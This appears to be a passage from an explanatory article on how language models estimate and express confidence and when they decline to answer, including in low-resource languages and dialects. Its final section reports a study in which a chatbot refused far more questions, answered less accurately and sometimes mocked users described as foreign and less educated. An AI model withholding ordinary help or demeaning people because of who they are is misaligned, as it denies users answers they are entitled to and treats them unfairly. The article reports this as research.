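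A second model can also grade the answer, but it may be too lenient in rare languages. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, models that graded text gave systematically higher scores in languages with less data, although models usually perform worse in those languages. The paper suggests that a model grades less strictly when it has learned only roughly what good writing looks like in a language. Grouping answers by meaning may have the same weakness, because it also requires a model that understands the language.

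All of these scores may depend more on the question than on the answer. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) tested ten ways of estimating confidence on 11 models, using four collections of English questions. Most of the methods gave similar scores to answers with different meanings. The study excluded methods based on agreement because they don't score individual answers.

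Xia and colleagues used a simulation to show why ordinary measures miss this problem. They invented a score that depends only on how hard each question is and ignores the answer. Its calibration error of 0.01 and AUROC of 0.83 both look good, but among questions of equal difficulty it would separate right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. The tourist could learn from such a score that Buginese weddings are an obscure subject, but it would be just as low for a correct answer as for an invented one.

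### Whether models act on their own doubt

Most people who use a chatbot never see a confidence score, so they depend on the model to decide when to decline to answer. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether a model's internal confidence influences that decision. They turned 1,000 factual questions into multiple-choice questions with four options and recorded the models' confidence, then asked them again with a fifth option, to decline. The new prompt told the models to be careful because some questions might have no right answer, although every question had one.

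GPT-4o answered 63.7% of the questions correctly in the first round. In the second, it declined 56.6%, got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong. The less confident it had been at first, the more likely it was to decline. Confidence predicted whether it declined about ten times as strongly as the difficulty of the question or any other factor tested. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or decline when its confidence was about 77%.

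To show that confidence causes abstention, the researchers changed the internal activity of another model, Gemma 3 27B. They calculated the difference between its average activity on 25 high-confidence questions and on 25 low-confidence questions, then added or subtracted this difference while the model worked on new questions. The model declined 66.5% of the questions at the strongest low-confidence setting and 7.0% at the strongest high-confidence setting.

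The models used their confidence when deciding whether to answer, but they withheld many right answers. Assuming GPT-4o would otherwise have given the same answers as before, it withheld 53% of its right answers (about 337) and 63% of its wrong ones (229), only a little better than declining at random. Its confidence scores separated right from wrong answers much better than its decisions did, with an AUROC of 0.90 on similar questions, so a developer-set threshold on those scores would probably have been more selective. The cautious prompt may partly explain why the models withheld so many right answers.

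Small changes in wording also mattered. In a later round, Kumaran and colleagues told each model to decline to answer whenever its confidence was below a stated level. Gemma almost completely ignored the instruction as worded for GPT-4o until the level reached 80%, but it followed most of 20 rewordings. The researchers left Llama 3.1 70B out of the analysis because it had declined to answer only 4% of the questions when given the option.

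The experiment tested models from 2024 and 2025 on questions from SimpleQA, an English test, so it doesn't show whether models decline appropriately in other languages. If abstention works the same way in those languages, a model that is overconfident in Yoruba, a major language of Nigeria, would answer questions in Yoruba that it should decline.

### Confidence in languages with little training data

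In *Teaching LLMs to Abstain across Languages via Multilingual Feedback*, Feng, Shi and colleagues (2024) applied abstention methods developed for English to questions in other languages. They compared eight languages that are common in training data with seven that are less common, including Bengali, Tamil and Nepali. A language that is scarce in training data can still be widely spoken, as Bengali is, with more than 200 million speakers.

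Their measure, abstain accuracy, is the share of questions on which the model either answered correctly or declined when its answer would have been wrong. A model that is right half the time scores 50% whether it answers everything or declines everything. Scores were up to 20.5 percentage points lower for the languages with less data. Stated confidence failed visibly with Aya-13B, a model designed for many languages. It gave meaningful confidence scores in languages with plenty of data, but in the others it repeated one number, such as 0.8, for almost every question, so any threshold would release nearly all the answers or none.

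Feng and colleagues proposed having the model criticise its own answer in related languages. The model first answers the question. It then writes a paragraph of feedback in each of the three languages closest to that of the question, based on features such as grammar, sounds, ancestry and geography. Finally, it reads all three paragraphs and decides whether its answer is true, and abstains if not. These are GPT-4's abstain accuracies on translated exam questions:

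| Language of the feedback | Languages with more data | Languages with less data |
|---|---|---|
| English | 78.9% | 61.7% |
| Same as the question | 72.8% | 61.3% |
| Three chosen at random | 69.8% | 63.1% |
| Three related languages | 78.5% | 67.8% |

Related languages helped most where data were scarce, although a gap of nearly 11 points remained. Feedback was most useful when the paragraphs contradicted each other, which happened most often with related languages. The method takes five steps instead of one, so it needs considerably more computation per question. It also relied on machine-translated questions, so some errors may come from bad translations. *mmPISA-bench* (2026), a newer test in 43 languages, reduces that problem by using official human translations of PISA school-test questions.

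Alfarano, Bacciu and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty from Reasoning*, compared nine ways of measuring uncertainty in 22 languages, using multiple-choice questions on which the models wrote out their reasoning. They found a simpler remedy for languages with little data, which was to leave the question in that language but have the model reason in English. This made the uncertainty scores substantially better at showing which answers to trust and closed the gap with well-documented languages. They conclude that models mostly understand questions in these languages but become unreliable when they have to write in them.

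This seems to conflict with Feng and colleagues' finding that English feedback helped less than feedback in related languages. The difference could be due to the two-year gap between the models, or to the tasks, since one involved criticising a finished answer and the other reasoning towards one. English reasoning also can't supply a fact that the model never learned, so it should help the Buginese speaker who asks about the sky much more than one who asks about a local wedding custom.

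Alfarano and colleagues also found that token probabilities were the best measure of uncertainty in smaller models, and stated confidence was the best in larger ones. The repeated 0.8 that Feng and colleagues saw may therefore be a weakness of small or older models.

Instruction tuning, the training that turns a language model into a chatbot, can inflate the model's confidence. Developers train the model on example requests and answers, mostly in well-documented languages. In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared three small models before and after instruction tuning. The table shows averages over 42 languages for one of their sets of examples. They tested label smoothing, a change to the training, as a remedy.

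| Model | Accuracy, before → after | Calibration error, before → after | Calibration error with label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 32.6% → 37.2% | 0.05 → 0.32 | 0.04 |
| Mistral 7B | 35.4% → 37.2% | 0.04 → 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.1% → 43.9% | 0.02 → 0.07 | 0.03 |

The averages include languages in which accuracy rose, but in Yoruba, which was absent from the tuning examples, the models became more confident without becoming more accurate. The damage ranged from about 1 percentage point of calibration error in Mistral to 27 in the smallest model. It may therefore be minor in much larger models, but Huang and colleagues tested none above 8 billion parameters.

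Ordinary training pushes the probability of each token in the examples towards 100%. Label smoothing set at 0.1 lowers the target to about 90% and divides the remaining 10% evenly among all the tokens the model can write. This discourages extreme confidence in general, which is probably why it improved calibration in Yoruba without any Yoruba examples. Accuracy hardly changed. The experiment did not test whether smoothing also makes wrong answers easier to pick out.

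Other researchers look for better signals of confidence inside the model. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) reports large differences in calibration between English and more than 100 other languages. Confidence scores from the model's middle layers were better calibrated than those from its last layer, and choosing the layers separately for each language improved calibration further. *Shared Doubt* (2026) trains a confidence estimator in one language and applies it to others without new examples. This would be useful for languages with few labelled answers, but the tests mostly covered well-documented European languages and used models with 8 billion parameters.

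### Questions in written dialects

Someone who writes in a dialect avoids the errors of speech recognition, because the words reach the model intact. The model may still misread them. Coggins, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *That Ain’t Right*, put the same 100 factual questions to three chatbots in standard American English, African American English and West African Pidgin English, in which "wetin" means "what". These are the percentages of wrong answers:

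| Model | Standard American English | African American English | West African Pidgin English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 45% | 48% | 53% |
| GPT-4o mini | 54% | 57% | 64% |
| Grok 2 | 56% | 55% | 69% |

African American English made little difference, but all three models' error rates rose by 8 to 13 percentage points in Pidgin. The increase was significant for GPT-4o mini and Grok 2 in the researchers' test, but that test treated the error rate in standard English as exact, even though it also came from only 100 questions. The dialect versions were produced by software and reviewed by a speaker, so they may differ from what people write. The high error rates in standard English are partly due to outdated reference answers. All three models are from 2024 or early 2025.

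The models rarely indicated that they had not understood a question. In a question about NASA, one mistook "chai", a West African interjection, for the name of a scientist. It would have been better to ask what the word meant. *Wrong with Confidence* counts such a request for missing information as appropriate abstention. Coggins and colleagues limited answers to fewer than 20 words, which may have discouraged the models from asking. They also marked answers only as right or wrong, so their results don't show how many errors came from misreading the dialect and how many from not knowing the answer.

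### How people read expressions of doubt

A chatbot's warning protects users only if they recognise it as a warning. *Relying on the Unreliable*, by Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, found that models answering in English were reluctant to express uncertainty even when they were wrong. When prompted to express confidence, the models got an average of 47% of their confident answers wrong.

In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) extended this work to French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. They gave three models from 2024 about 7,500 exam questions in each language and asked for answers with phrases such as "I think" or "it's definitely". On average, 15% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong, ranging from 11% in English to 18% in Mandarin. It got about 22% of all the questions wrong, so its strongly worded answers were somewhat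 more likely to be right than its answers overall. In the two Llama models, 39% and 49% of the strongly worded answers were wrong, and the wording was almost unrelated to accuracy.

GPT-4o also followed each language's norms for expressing certainty. It used weak expressions such as "I think" in 59% of its Japanese answers, and strong ones in 80% of its Mandarin answers, compared with 42% in English.

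Researchers showed bilingual people difficult geography questions with the beginning of a chatbot's reply, such as "I think it's…", and asked them to choose between relying on the reply and looking up the answer themselves. The same people were more likely to rely on a hedged reply in Japanese than on its English translation, probably because hedging is more routine in Japanese. The extra hedging in Japanese therefore did not reduce the risk of relying on a wrong answer. People in every language relied too much on strongly worded replies, and earlier research found that people relied even more on plain statements that expressed no level of confidence.

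None of the five languages is poorly documented, but the result matters for languages that are. A developer who translates "I'm not certain" into Yoruba can't assume that readers will take it as seriously as English speakers do. Rathi and colleagues had participants choose between relying on a reply and looking up the answer. This simple method could test warnings in any language with enough willing speakers.

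### Refusals that depend on who is asking

Some refusals look like honest doubt but have a different cause. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2026), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, placed a short description of the user before each of 1,817 multiple-choice questions. The descriptions varied in education, command of English and country of origin, while the questions stayed the same. Claude 3 Opus refused these shares of the questions:

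| Described user | Questions refused |
|---|---|
| No description | 3.6% |
| American, more educated | 3.3% |
| American, less educated | 3.0% |
| Foreign, more educated | 3.8% |
| Foreign, less educated | 10.9% |

The refusal rate tripled for users who had both a foreign background and little education, but neither trait alone raised it much. In some refusals, the model said it couldn't give a confident answer "based on the background you shared", although it answered the same question correctly for other users. About 44% of its refusals to less educated users contained condescending or mocking language. It also refused to answer questions from less educated users from Iran or Russia on certain topics, including anatomy, nuclear power and the attacks of 11 September 2001.

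Claude 3 Opus's accuracy on science questions also fell, from 95.6% with no description of the user to 94.8% for an educated Iranian, 91.7% for a less educated American and 69.3% for a less educated Iranian. Refusals count as failures in these figures, so they account for part of the drop.

The other two models behaved differently. GPT-4 almost never refused, and its accuracy on science questions fell by at most about 3 percentage points for users from the United States, Iran or China. Llama 3 8B was less accurate on science questions with several of the user descriptions, including one of an educated American, so the presence of extra text, rather than its content, may have caused the drop.

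Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings may have taught models to withhold information from people they might mislead. Prejudice in the training data could also contribute. The setting is artificial, since few people introduce themselves before asking a science question, but chatbots that remember earlier conversations may hold similar information about their users. All three models date from 2024, so the figures may not apply to current chatbots.

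A tester can find the cause of a refusal by asking the same question several times with and without the description of the user. If the model keeps failing without the description, it probably lacks the information and is right to abstain. If it answers correctly without the description but refuses with it, the description is causing the refusal. More training data about Iran or a better confidence threshold would not fix that kind of refusal, because the model can already answer the question.
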